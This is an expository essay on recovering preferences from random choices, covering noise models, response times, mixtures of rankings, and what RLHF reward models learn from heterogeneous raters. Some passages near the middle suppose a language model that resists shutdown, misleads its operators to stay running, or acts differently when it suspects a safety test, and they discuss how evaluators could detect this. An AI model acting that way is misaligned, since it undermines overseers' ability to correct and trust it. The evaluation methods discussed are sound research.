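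If the researcher can change the actual values without changing the chooser's expectations, the extra term cancels when the log odds before and after the change are subtracted. In this example, the log odds are 2.55 when a is better and 0.55 when it is worse. The difference of 2 correctly measures the change in the utility gap from −λ to +λ. But a chooser who notices that the values have changed may change its expectations, so the researcher has to prevent this, for instance by mixing the two situations at random in fixed proportions.

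### Why more risk aversion can look like less

Even symmetric noise with a known distribution can mislead a researcher who is estimating a trait such as risk aversion. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2018) shows this for the usual approach, which is to calculate the expected utility of each gamble and add random noise of a fixed size. Under this approach, beyond some level of risk aversion, a more risk-averse chooser can pick the riskier option more often than a less risk-averse one.

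A chooser can take $5 for certain or a gamble with an even chance of $10 or $2. A common utility function for money is u(x) = x^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), or log x when ρ is 1. A higher ρ means more aversion to risk. The table uses logistic noise with a scale of 0.05, and its second column gives the certain amount that the chooser values as much as the gamble.

| Risk aversion ρ | Gamble is worth | Expected utility of gamble minus safe option | Frequency of choosing gamble |
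|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $5.24 | +0.104 | 89.0% |
| 1 | $4.47 | −0.112 | 9.7% |
| 2 | $3.33 | −0.100 | 11.9% |
| 3 | $2.77 | −0.045 | 28.9% |
| 5 | $2.38 | −0.007 | 46.3% |

A chooser with a ρ of 5 values the gamble at less than half the safe $5, but still picks it 46% of the time. As ρ rises, the utility function flattens at these amounts, and the utility differences shrink while the noise stays the same size, so the noise eventually determines most of the choices.

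Two values of ρ can therefore fit the same data. A frequency of 12% fits both a ρ of 2 and a ρ of about 0.93, at which the gamble is worth $4.57. Repeating the question cannot distinguish choosers with these two values, even though the researcher knows both the link and the noise scale. Offering another gamble might. A researcher who looked only at the first gamble and assumed that choosing it more often means less risk aversion could rank two choosers in the wrong order.

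Apesteguia and Ballester remedy this by putting the randomness in the trait itself. For each choice, the chooser draws a value of ρ from some distribution and picks whichever option is better for that value, with no other noise. In this example, it picks the gamble whenever ρ is below about 0.65. Moving the whole distribution toward higher ρ can only make the gamble less likely to be chosen. If ρ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the chooser picks the gamble about 29% of the time when the average ρ is 0.93 and 0.3% of the time when it is 2.

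A side effect of this remedy is that symmetric variation in a trait usually produces asymmetric variation in utility. In an example by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, a chooser picks between $1 for certain and a one-in-twenty chance of $20. The utility of x dollars is x^α, and α varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4. The chooser takes the safe dollar whenever α is below 1, which is 60% of the time. Yet the gamble's utility is higher on average, by about 0.05, because it far exceeds the dollar's utility when α is high.

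But that average depends on how the utilities are scaled. The formula x^α gives $1 a utility of 1 on every occasion. Dividing all the utilities by 20^α gives $20 a utility of 1 on every occasion instead. This changes none of the choices, but the safe dollar now has the higher average utility, again by about 0.05. Choices alone don't determine which scaling is right, so in this model they don't determine whether the gamble is better on average.

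### What response times add

Response times can settle some of these cases. People usually take longer over close decisions than over easy ones, a pattern psychologists have found in tasks from comparing numbers to choosing favorite colors. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer assume that a chooser decides faster when the noisy gap on that occasion is larger, in either direction. They call the relationship between gap size and response time a chronometric function, and their theorem does not require the researcher to know its exact form.

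Let p(a) be the choice frequency of a, and let F_a(t) be the share of those choices that the chooser makes within time t. Define p(b) and F_b(t) in the same way. The theorem says that if

p(a) × F_a(t) ≥ p(b) × F_b(t) for every time t,

then a has at least as high a utility as b. If the inequality is strict at some t, a has a strictly higher utility. In other words, if the researcher had stopped the clock at any moment, the chooser would have picked a at least as often as b by then. The noise must average zero, but it can have any shape.

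The proof uses the fact that, for every time t, there is a gap size x at which the choice takes exactly t. The chooser picks a within time t when the noisy gap is x or more, and picks b within time t when it is −x or less. The condition therefore means that, for every x, gaps of x or more in favor of a are at least as common as gaps of x or more in favor of b. The average gap equals the area under P(gap ≥ x) − P(gap ≤ −x) as x runs from zero upward. Because that difference is never negative, the average gap is not negative either.

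Suppose a choice takes two seconds when the gap is of size 1 and one second when it is of size 2. The chooser with noisy gaps of +2 on 60% of occasions and −1 on 40% picks a after one second and b after two. Option a is ahead at every moment from one second on, so the theorem correctly implies that a is better. The other chooser, with gaps of +1 and −2, picks b after one second and a after two. Option b is ahead until two seconds have passed, and a is ahead afterward. The condition fails in both directions, so the theorem doesn't determine which option is better.

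The condition can therefore stop a researcher from trusting a misleading majority, but it can never show that the minority option is better. By a late enough time every choice has been counted, so an option that satisfies the condition must have won at least half of all choices. To conclude that b is better in the second example, the researcher would need to know the chronometric function itself. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, show that knowing it is enough to recover the entire distribution of noisy gaps.

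The condition is fairly easy to meet when the majority is large. If the chooser picks a 75% of the time, the condition allows F_b(t) to be up to three times F_a(t). Data from any model with symmetric noise satisfy the condition automatically, so a researcher who believes in the logit model loses nothing by checking it, except that sampling error in the estimated response times could make the check fail.

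The authors applied their method to Clithero's 2018 data, in which people repeatedly chose between snacks. According to Benkert and colleagues, slightly more than 60% of the choices that varied revealed a preference without any assumption about the shape of the noise. In two sets of choices between lotteries, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that the condition revealed preferences for 57% and 77% of choices. In 19% and 14% of the cycles where it revealed every preference, those preferences were cyclical, which would rule out utilities. But the theorem is about exact distributions, and each person answered a question at most 48 times, so some of those cycles may come from sampling error.

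If the noise is symmetric, response times can also predict choices that the researcher has never observed. Suppose a person usually picks both a and b over a reference option z. For each pair, the researcher finds the time by which the person has picked a or b over z in half of all trials, counting the trials where the person picked z. Half of all noisy gaps are larger than the true gap, and larger gaps produce faster choices, so this is the time a choice with the true gap takes. A shorter time for a than for b means that a is further above z, so the person should usually pick a over b.

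On the snack data, this method predicted 80.7% of new choices correctly. In *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani then tried it on the two sets of lottery choices and got 76% and 72% right. Standard methods, which fitted a risk aversion parameter to each person's choices, got at most 60% and 59%. Some of the advantage may come from allowing any ranking of the lotteries, whereas the standard methods allowed only rankings that one parameter could produce. When Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani also assumed a common link and predicted exact choice frequencies, the advantage disappeared.

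All of these results depend on the chronometric function. The main theorem requires it to be the same for both options, so that choices take equally long when the leanings toward a and b are equally strong. Suppose the chooser with gaps of +1 and −2 rests a finger on the button for a, and this cuts the time for choosing a from two seconds to 0.9. Option a is now ahead at every moment, and the theorem would wrongly imply that a is better. Random variation in speed does much less harm if it is unrelated to the options. The researcher can also correct for people who are slow in general by dividing each person's times by their time on a simple baseline question.

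### Response times and AI

Some researchers now use human raters' response times to learn rewards. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) treats a quick choice between two answers as a sign of a strong preference. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model cannot adapt correctly to every new type of rater from their choices alone, and that adding response times solves this problem under a drift-diffusion model. In this model, evidence accumulates at a rate equal to the reward gap, plus random fluctuations, until it reaches one of two boundaries. With the boundaries at +½ and −½, the reward gap equals P(a over b) − ½ divided by the average response time. If a rater chooses a over b 73% of the time and takes 0.23 time units on average, the reward gap is 1.

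This formula requires the time spent deciding, but a rater's recorded time also includes reading. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 between item length and response time when people chose between explanations. Raters may also take longer to compare longer answers, so a quick choice between short answers could be mistaken for a strong preference.

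A language model that answers with a single token has nothing comparable to a response time, because it does the same amount of computation for a prompt of a given length whether the choice is close or easy. For reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, the number of tokens written is a more plausible counterpart.

Reasoning length partly tracks how difficult people find a task. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites earlier work on seven kinds of reasoning task, in which reasoning length correlated with average human response times at between 0.34 and 0.89. The study of explanations still found a clear correlation for GPT-OSS-120b after adjusting for prompt length. The relationship was weaker in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), in which people and models judged how likely various conclusions were. Gemini-3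 reasoned longer about items that people disagreed on more, with a correlation of 0.50, but no model's reasoning length had a correlation above 0.25 with human response times.

These correlations compare models with people across different questions. To use the theorem, a researcher would need to know that when a model answers the same question repeatedly, it writes less when it leans more strongly toward one option, and that this relationship is the same for both options. The second requirement looks doubtful for questions about values, because a model might write several paragraphs of justification whenever it picks a controversial option, however strongly it leans toward it.

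A researcher could start with choices where the right answer is obvious, such as $10 against $9, $5 or $1, and check whether reasoning gets shorter as the difference grows. Swapping the order and labels of the options would show whether the model takes longer to reach one answer than the other. Passing these checks would be encouraging but would not guarantee that reasoning length works the same way for moral or political choices.

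Token scores offer a more direct approach in open models. For one-token answers, the researcher knows the exact distribution of the sampling noise and can also observe the unknown part, which is how the scores vary with wording, order and context. For example, a researcher might ask the same question in 100 wordings and find that the score for a is 1 higher than the score for b in 60 of them and 2 lower in the other 40. These are the same noisy gaps as in the opening example, but here the researcher can observe them directly and calculate their average, −0.2.

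The example also shows that temperature can change which option the model picks most often. Near a temperature of zero, the model picks a in 60% of answers. At a temperature of 1, it picks a in 73% of answers to the first group of wordings and 12% of answers to the second, or 48.6% overall. At low temperatures, the majority choice depends on how many wordings favor each option, and at high temperatures it depends on the average score gap.

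Calling that average a utility difference still requires two assumptions. One is that a token score measures how much the model favors an outcome, but it might partly measure how readily the model writes a particular letter. The other is that the 100 wordings should count equally. The researcher wrote them, and a different set could have given an average with the opposite sign.

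## When several preferences lie behind the same frequencies

If 60 wordings of a question lead a language model to favor a and 40 lead it to favor b, an average of the scores may describe the model poorly. The wordings may put it into different states, each with its own fixed ranking of the options. Its choice frequencies then come from a mixture of rankings, and a researcher would want to know which rankings the mixture contains and how common each is. The same problem arises with a population of human raters who each have one fixed ranking.

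A mixture can produce frequencies that no single set of utilities with a common link could. *The Limits of Identification in Discrete Choice* (Chambers and Turansick, 2024) discusses a classic case from voting theory. Write abcd for the ranking that puts a first and d last, and suppose the rankings abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc are equally common. Then a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a, each 75% of the time. The majority choices form a cycle even though each ranking is consistent.

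### From pairs to larger menus

Pairwise choices reveal little about a mixture of rankings. Suppose a chooser has the ranking abc half the time and cba the other half. It picks each option in any pair 50% of the time. So does a chooser that has the ranking bac half the time and cab the other half. Offering all three options together distinguishes them, because the first chooser then picks a and c half the time each, while the second picks b and c half the time each.

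With three options, the frequencies from every menu always determine the mixture, and subtraction is enough to find it. Option b ranks above c in abc, bac and bca, and first in bac and bca. The share of abc is therefore how often b is chosen from {b, c} minus how often b is chosen from {a, b, c}. For the abc–cba chooser this gives 50% − 0% = 50%, and for the bac–cab chooser it gives 50% − 50% = 0%. Relabeling the options gives the shares of the other five rankings.

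With four options, choice frequencies don't always determine the mixture of rankings behind them. A mixture gives each of the 24 possible rankings a share, and 23 of these shares are free because the total must be 100%. The choice frequencies provide only 17 independent numbers: one from each of the six pairs, two from each of the four menus of three, and three from the full menu.

Peter Fishburn published the standard example in 1998. *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model* (Caradonna and Turansick, 2024) uses a version in which one person chooses among an apple, a banana, some cherries and a dragonfruit (a, b, c and d). The person's ranking, from best to worst, might be abcd half the time and badc the other half, or it might be abdc half the time and bacd the other half. These two mixtures have no ranking in common, but they produce the same frequencies on every menu. If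 the menu includes both a and b, the person picks each half the time, and if it includes only one of them, the person always picks that one. From {c, d}, the person picks each half the time.

Even unlimited data from every menu may not show which rankings occur, let alone how often. *Identification in the Random Utility Model* (Turansick, 2021) proves that whenever several mixtures of rankings fit the frequencies from all menus, at least two of them contain different sets of rankings. The data therefore identify which rankings occur only when they also identify how often each one does.

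Turansick also proves that data from a logit model never determine the mixture of rankings when there are four or more options. Suppose a chooser with four options, a, b, c and d, picks equally often among those on any menu. An equal mixture of all 24 rankings fits, but so does one that drops abcd and badc and doubles the shares of abdc and bacd. The earlier result that a known noise distribution reveals the utility gaps still holds. The logit model gives a unique answer because it assumes that the noise is independent across options, which the frequencies cannot confirm.

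### Swapping the lower parts of two rankings

*Identification in Stochastic Choice* (Caradonna and Turansick, 2026) illustrates how much this can change the estimated size of a group, using an example with four groups of voters and four transport policies: regional high-speed rail (a), local buses and subways (b), congestion pricing (c), and bike lanes and pedestrian zones (d). The table shows the groups' original shares and the two most extreme alternatives that fit the same data.

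| Group | Ranking | Original share | Fewest suburban commuters | Most suburban commuters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-picture activists | abcd | 25% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Incrementalists | badc | 25% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Suburban commuters | abdc | 37.5% | 25% | 62.5% |
| Urban commuters | bacd | 12.5% | 0% | 37.5% |

In all three columns, 62.5% of voters prefer a to b, 37.5% prefer c to d, and everyone prefers both a and b to both c and d. These facts determine every choice frequency, so the frequencies are the same in all three columns. Suburban commuters could therefore make up anywhere from 25% to 62.5% of the population, and polling more voters on more menus would not narrow the range.

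To get from one column to another, Caradonna and Turansick use an operation they call a Ryser swap:

1. Find two rankings with the same options in their top k places, in any order. Here abcd and badc both have a and b in the top two.
2. Cut both rankings below those places and exchange the lower parts, which turns ab|cd and ba|dc into ab|dc and ba|cd.
3. Take an equal share of the population away from each of the old rankings and give it to the new ones.

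Starting from the original shares, a swap can move all the activists and incrementalists, each 25% of the population, into the two commuter groups, which produces the last column. In the other direction, the swap has to stop after 12.5%, when no urban commuters remain.

A swap can't be detected from the choice frequencies on any menu. If a menu includes any option from the upper part, the chooser picks one of those, so only the upper order matters. Otherwise, only the lower order matters. The swap changes which upper order goes with which lower order, but not how many voters have each upper order or each lower order.

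Caradonna and Turansick prove that two mixtures produce the same frequencies on every menu if and only if a finite series of swaps turns one into the other. Sometimes this takes more than one swap. With six options, an equal mixture of abcdef, baefcd and cdbafe has the same frequencies as an equal mixture of abefcd, bacdfe and cdbaef. The rankings abcdef and baefcd have the same top two options, so exchanging their last four places gives abefcd and bacdef. The ranking bacdef, which is in neither mixture, has the same top four options as cdbafe, so exchanging their last two places gives bacdfe and cdbaef.

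This result makes identified sets practical to calculate. A researcher finds any mixture that fits the data, then uses linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find how far swaps can raise or lower the share in question before another share becomes negative. The resulting range is the narrowest that follows from the data without further assumptions.

### The missing correlation

The voter data don't show how choices from different menus are correlated. A poll on {a, b} shows that 62.5% pick a, and a poll on {c, d} shows that 37.5% pick c, but neither shows how many people would pick both a and c. Those people are the activists, and their share can be anything from 0% to 37.5%. Elementary probability gives the same limits, because the overlap between two groups can't exceed the smaller group and must be at least the amount by which their combined shares exceed 100%.

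The missing correlation could matter a great deal for AI systems. Suppose a researcher runs a language model under many different system prompts. In 10% of cases it prefers resisting shutdown to accepting it, and in 10% of cases it prefers misleading its operators to being candid. These frequencies fit two possibilities. The two preferences may occur in different cases, so that whenever the model resists shutdown, it does so openly. Or they may occur in the same cases, and the model would lie to stay running.

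If the frequencies were 80% and 70% instead, at least half of the cases would have to combine both preferences. Frequencies are least informative about combinations when both preferences are rare, as developers of a mostly well-behaved model would expect them to be. Larger menus can help if options from the two questions compete. They would not help if the model always ranked both shutdown options above both honesty options, just as every voter ranks a and b above c and d.

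Choice frequencies still reveal a good deal about the mixture. Caradonna and Turansick's 2024 paper cites a 1978 theorem by Jean-Claude Falmagne, under which two mixtures produce the same frequencies exactly when, for every option x and every set of other options, they agree on how often the options in that set, and no others, rank above x. Data from all menus therefore show how often x is the best option, how often it is the worst, and how often it comes third behind a and b. They may not show whether a or b ranked first on those occasions. A developer who only wants to know how often a model will pick x from a given menu can ignore this ambiguity, because every mixture that fits the data gives the same answer.

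To learn about combinations, the researcher has to observe the same chooser, in the same state, choosing from several menus. Lin (2020) argues in *Random Non-Expected Utility* that such joint data from a limited number of menus may restore a unique answer, depending on which preferences are possible. With human raters, this means recording who made each comparison and giving the same person several related ones.

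If a researcher asks a language model about both shutdown and honesty in one conversation, its first answer may influence its second. To avoid this, the researcher can save a conversation, ask about shutdown in some copies, and ask about honesty in others. All the copies start from the same state, and no answer can affect another. Repeating this with many saved conversations would show whether those that lead the model to resist shutdown also lead it to mislead its operators. If the answers vary as much between copies of one conversation as between different conversations, the variation comes from sampling rather than from lasting states.

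### Ruling out rankings

Without joint data, a researcher can still get a unique answer by assuming that some rankings never occur. In the voter example, ruling out any one of the four groups is enough, but the answer depends on which one. Suburban commuters make up 25% of the population if there are no urban commuters, and 62.5% if there are no activists. Both answers fit the data perfectly, so the researcher can't tell from the data if they ruled out the wrong group.

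Turansick provides a simple way to check whether a mixture that fits data from all menus is the only one that does. It is, unless it contains two rankings that allow a swap, meaning that they have the same options in their top k places but order both those options and the remaining ones differently.

A less arbitrary way to rule out rankings is to assume that options and choosers lie along a common scale. For example, policies might run from cheap to expensive and voters from frugal to free-spending. Preferences are single-crossing if, moving along the line of choosers, the ranking of any two options switches at most once, and always in favor of the option further along the scale. *Single-Crossing Random Utility Models* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu, 2017) shows that, under this assumption, choice frequencies determine a unique set of rankings and the share of choosers who hold each one.

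The answer still depends on the scale. Suppose the policies are ordered a, b, c, d from high to low. The only single-crossing mixture that fits the voter data then runs from badc (37.5%) through abdc (25%) to abcd (37.5%), so a overtakes b, and then c overtakes d. If the order is a, b, d, c instead, the mixture runs from bacd (37.5%) to abdc (62.5%), and d overtakes c. Swapping two neighboring policies on the assumed scale moves the estimated share of suburban commuters from the bottom of the identified set to the top. Turansick makes the same point with Fishburn's original example.

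Single-crossing is therefore only as credible as the scale used to order the options. It is plausible for gambles ordered by risk, where choosers differ mainly in risk aversion, but less plausible for descriptions of world events.

Some data fit a mixture of rankings but no single-crossing mixture. For these cases, Caradonna and Turansick propose a weaker condition, swap-progressivity, which selects exactly one mixture whenever any mixture fits and agrees with the single-crossing answer if there is one. The selected mixture fits the data no better than the alternatives, so selecting it is a convention that doesn't show which mixture describes the population.

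### Lotteries

Lotteries can reveal correlations that choices between fixed outcomes leave hidden. Suppose there are four prizes. Every chooser gives the worst a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, but choosers differ in the utilities u₁ and u₂ that they give the two middle prizes. Consider two populations:

| | Half of the choosers | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Population A | u₁ = 0.2, u₂ = 0.6 | u₁ = 0.4, u₂ = 0.8 |
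| Population B | u₁ = 0.2, u₂ = 0.8 | u₁ = 0.4, u₂ = 0.6 |

If the researcher offers a choice between one middle prize and some chance of the best prize, the two populations respond identically, because the choice depends on only one of the two utilities. They respond differently when the researcher offers a coin flip between the two middle prizes against a gamble with a 45% chance of the best prize and a 55% chance of the worst. The coin flip has an expected utility of (u₁ + u₂)/2. This is 0.4 for half of population A and 0.6 for the other half, so only the second half takes the coin flip, while in population B it is 0.5 for everyone, so everyone takes it.

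Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *Random Expected Utility*, developed the theory of choosers who maximize expected utility with a utility function drawn at random. They proved that the choice frequencies uniquely determine the distribution of utility functions. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, gives a short proof for monetary prizes that needs only pairs of lotteries. The researcher can vary the probabilities to find the distribution of every weighted sum of the unknown utilities, such as u₁ + u₂ or u₁ − 3u₂. By a standard theorem of Cramér and Wold, these distributions together determine the joint distribution of the utilities, much as X-rays from every angle determine the shape of an object.

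The proof uses unlimited data on infinitely many pairs of lotteries, but expected utility can also help with a short list. Caradonna and Turansick consider these four:

- a: an even chance of $10 or $20
- b: an even chance of $5 or $25
- c: a 25% chance of $10 and a 75% chance of $20
- d: a 25% chance of $5 and a 75% chance of $25

Anyone who prefers more money prefers c to a and d to b. Lottery c is equivalent to an even chance of playing a or getting $20, and d to an even chance of playing b or getting $25. So an expected utility maximizer who prefers b to a must also prefer d to c. Only five of the 24 rankings meet these requirements, and choice frequencies determine the share of choosers with each one. If 40% of choosers prefer b to a and 70% prefer d to c, then exactly 40% prefer both. Without the theory, the overlap could be anywhere from 10% to 40%.

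The uniqueness result assumes that choosers maximize expected utility, and people often don't. In the Allais paradox, for example, many people make two choices between lotteries that no expected utility maximizer would make together. Lin shows that the result extends to some rival theories but not others. It holds under disappointment aversion, which adds one parameter for how much a chooser minds getting less than the lottery was worth to it. Under weighted utility, in which each prize also has a weight that changes how much its probability counts, uniqueness holds for three prizes but fails for four or more.

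It also fails for betweenness preferences, a broader class in which a random mixture of two lotteries is never better or worse than both of them. Lin's counterexample is a geometric version of Fishburn's. It takes two preferences that agree on which lotteries are better than the middle prize, then swaps their rankings of everything worse. The swap leaves every choice frequency unchanged, but half of the choosers now pick p over q and also p′ over q′, whereas none did before.

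### How many rankings an assumption can allow

Chambers and Turansick calculated how long a list of permitted rankings can be while still guaranteeing a unique answer. With n options and data from every menu, the list can contain at most (n − 2)2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2 rankings. This is one more than the number of independent choice frequencies, because the rankings' shares must also add up to 100%. They also found that a single-crossing list can contain at most n(n − 1)/2 + 1 rankings.

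| Options | Possible rankings | Most that any identified list can contain | Most that a single-crossing list can contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 | 7 |
| 5 | 120 | 50 | 11 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 1,794 | 37 |

With nine options, the researcher must rule out more than 99.5% of all rankings in advance to guarantee a unique answer. Even a short list may not be enough, since Fishburn's example has only four rankings, far below the limit of 18, and still has no unique answer. If the researcher offers only pairs, nine options give just 36 independent frequencies, so no list of more than 37 rankings can guarantee a unique answer. Experiments on language models often use many more than nine options, and Mazeika and colleagues offered their 500 options only in pairs.

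The limit applies when the shares of the permitted rankings can take any values. A model such as logit avoids the limit by permitting every ranking but making their shares depend on a few utilities. This restriction is just as severe, but less visible because it is an assumption about the noise.

### When different menus reach different choosers

The results above assume that every menu goes to the same mixture of choosers. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, gives an example in which this assumption fails. Half the users of a food delivery app prefer a sushi restaurant, *a*, to a pizzeria, *b*, and the other half prefer *b* to *a*. An expensive new sushi restaurant, *c*, is everyone's last choice. The app shows {*a*, *b*, *c*} to 90% of the sushi lovers and 10% of the pizza lovers, and {*a*, *b*} to everyone else. Users pick *a* in 10% of choices from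 {*a*, *b*} and 90% of choices from {*a*, *b*, *c*}. No user's opinion of *a* depends on *c*, but adding *c* seems to make *a* much more attractive because the app shows *c* mostly to sushi lovers.

Wang proves that consistent choosers can produce any frequencies if their preferences affect which menus they see. But the data are still informative if the researcher knows how often the app showed each menu. Here each menu went to half of the users, and nobody chose c, so every order shows whether that user prefers a to b. Counting all the orders together gives the correct share of users who prefer a to b, 50%. If everyone had seen {a, b, c}, between 45% and 50% would have picked a, because any of the 5% of users who picked a from {a, b} might have preferred c.

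Researchers who run their own experiments can avoid this problem by assigning menus at random. Records of ordinary use are riskier, because people with different purposes write different system prompts and present different options. But random assignment doesn't help if reading the menu changes the model's state. For example, an option that mentions disabling oversight could make a model respond as though it were in a safety test. The mixture of preferences behind its choices would then differ from the mixture on menus without that option.

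## What a reward model recovers from human comparisons

The people who rate answers for RLHF have lasting differences in what they want, but the standard method fits one utility function to all their choices, usually without accounting for who made which choice. Even with unlimited comparisons, the fitted scores can rank answers differently from the raters' average utility.

### The standard fit

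An answer's win rate against another answer is the share of comparisons between the two that it wins. If p(a, b) is the win rate of a against b, a reward model r predicts it as σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic link. Developers choose r to minimize the logit loss (also called cross-entropy), which is the average over all sampled pairs of

−p(a, b) log σ(r(a) − r(b)) − (1 − p(a, b)) log σ(r(b) − r(a)).

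For each pair, this loss is lowest when the prediction equals the win rate. If all raters share one utility function v and have logistic noise of the same scale s on every question, setting r equal to v/s matches every win rate. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the fit therefore recovers the raters' utility, apart from its unit and a constant for each prompt. The constants can't be recovered because raters only compare answers to the same prompt, so their choices don't show whether a good answer to one prompt is worth more than a good answer to another.

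When raters disagree, there may be no reward that matches all the win rates. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three answers, where the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each two thirds of the time. Matching these win rates would take three reward gaps of 0.69, which add up to 2.08. But the gaps around any cycle must add up to zero, so the best-fitting model gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

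Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss into two parts. One comes from differences between answers that the model's internal representation doesn't capture, and the other from win rates that no single score could match. A more detailed representation reduces the first part but can expose more cycles. In their experiments, the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. That probably reflects limited data or imperfect training, since a model with unlimited data could ignore any detail that didn't help.

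### Why strong preferences count for too little

A reward model can also match the win rates perfectly and still get the raters' average utility wrong. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which two types of rater compare an answer with a reference answer worth zero to everyone. In one version, 70% of raters gain 1 from the answer and 30% lose 3, so its average utility is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. The first group chooses the answer 73.1% of the time and the second group 4.7% of the time. Its overall win rate is therefore 0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 4.7% = 52.6%, and the reward model gives it a score of 0.10.

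The table shows what happens when the minority's loss changes and everything else stays the same.

| Loss to the 30% | Win rate | Fitted reward | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.2% | +0.37 | +0.4 |
| 2 | 54.7% | +0.19 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 52.6% | +0.10 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 51.2% | +0.05 | −2.3 |
| 100 | 51.2% | +0.05 | −29.3 |

The fitted reward never turns negative, because the most a rater can do is reject the answer every time. Raters who lose 3 already reject it 95% of the time, so a larger loss hardly changes their choices. The earlier examples with a single noisy chooser had the same gap between the mean and the median, but here the variation is between people.

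Aouad and colleagues also derive how much each rater counts when one reward model covers many questions. They assume that utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features and that the differences in features between compared answers are normally distributed. The fitted weights are then proportional to an average of the raters' own weights, in which raters count more if their choices are more variable. When a rater picks one answer with probability p, this variability is p(1 − p), or about 0.20 for a rater who picks it 73% of the time and 0.05 for one who picks it 95% of the time.

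With bell-curve data, the standard method still gives weight to the raters who care most, so the paper's conclusion that it ignores them is too strong. As preferences get stronger, a rater's variability falls only about as fast as the strength rises, so their total influence levels off rather than falling to zero. A rater whose utility gaps are typically around 10 has about 1.9 times as much influence as one whose gaps are typically around 1, whereas averaging utilities would give them ten times as much.

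### The Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when raters disagree, a reward model fitted in the standard way ranks answers by their average win rate against the other answers, given unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower.

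When the logit loss is at its minimum, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate. If the two differed, raising or lowering that answer's reward would reduce the loss. A higher reward always means a higher average predicted win rate, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by average observed win rate.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Their main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly and badly hurts the students who need it. Hidden context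 can also come from the instructions given to raters. One widely used dataset combines comparisons by raters looking for the more helpful answer with comparisons by raters looking for the less harmful one.

Averaging numerical ratings would not have this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that an ordinary least-squares fit to raters' utilities converges to average utility, even when there is hidden context. But raters would have to report their utilities as numbers on a common scale, which is hard to ensure.

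An average win rate also depends on which answers the developers happened to sample. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, illustrate this with two equally large groups of raters and three answers:

| Answer | Utility to group A | Utility to group B | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

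The second answer beats the first in 50.2% of comparisons, but the first beats the third in 57.5%, while the second beats the third in only 52.0%. If the third answer makes up 2% of the sampled answers and the other two are equally common, the reward model ranks the second answer highest. If the third makes up 4%, the reward model ranks the first highest, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed.

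Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using utilities they estimated for different political groups. Changing how often each option was sampled could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136.

The standard fit can also favor answers that nobody likes much. In another of their examples, a third of raters strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. But the fit ranks medium summaries first, because they beat each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons. They win this often because the raters with strong preferences still slightly prefer medium to the length they like least.

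### Why more raters don't help

A better method of fitting the model cannot solve this problem if each rater makes one anonymous comparison. The answer that 70% of raters like and 30% strongly dislike wins 52.6% of comparisons, but an answer that every rater valued at 0.10 would win the same share. The average utility is negative in the first case and positive in the second, and adding more raters would only make the estimate of 52.6% more precise. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons under any continuous link, even with only two answers and two types of rater.

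Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can reduce average utility. They put each rater's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and use β to measure how closely choices follow utility. When β is 5, a rater picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any method could achieve to the average utility this method achieves.

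For any method that uses one comparison per rater, they prove that the distortion can be at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers. This is 2.5 for a β of 5 and 5.0 for a β of 10.

The proof uses a population in which every answer wins exactly half its comparisons. Suppose β is 5, and 20% of raters value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the other 80% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The small group nearly always picks the special answer and the large group picks it 38% of the time, so it wins 50% of its comparisons overall. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08, but every pair of answers splits the raters evenly, so no method can find the special answer except by luck.

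The best possible guarantee comes from Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use a reward model. It is designed to find a mix of answers that wins at least half its comparisons against any other permitted mix. Gölz and colleagues show that, when β is 5, a mix's win rate minus one half is at most 1.25 times its own average utility minus 0.49 times its opponent's. The chosen mix wins at least half its comparisons with the best mix, so the best mix's average utility is at most 1.25/0.49, or about 2.5, times the chosen mix's.

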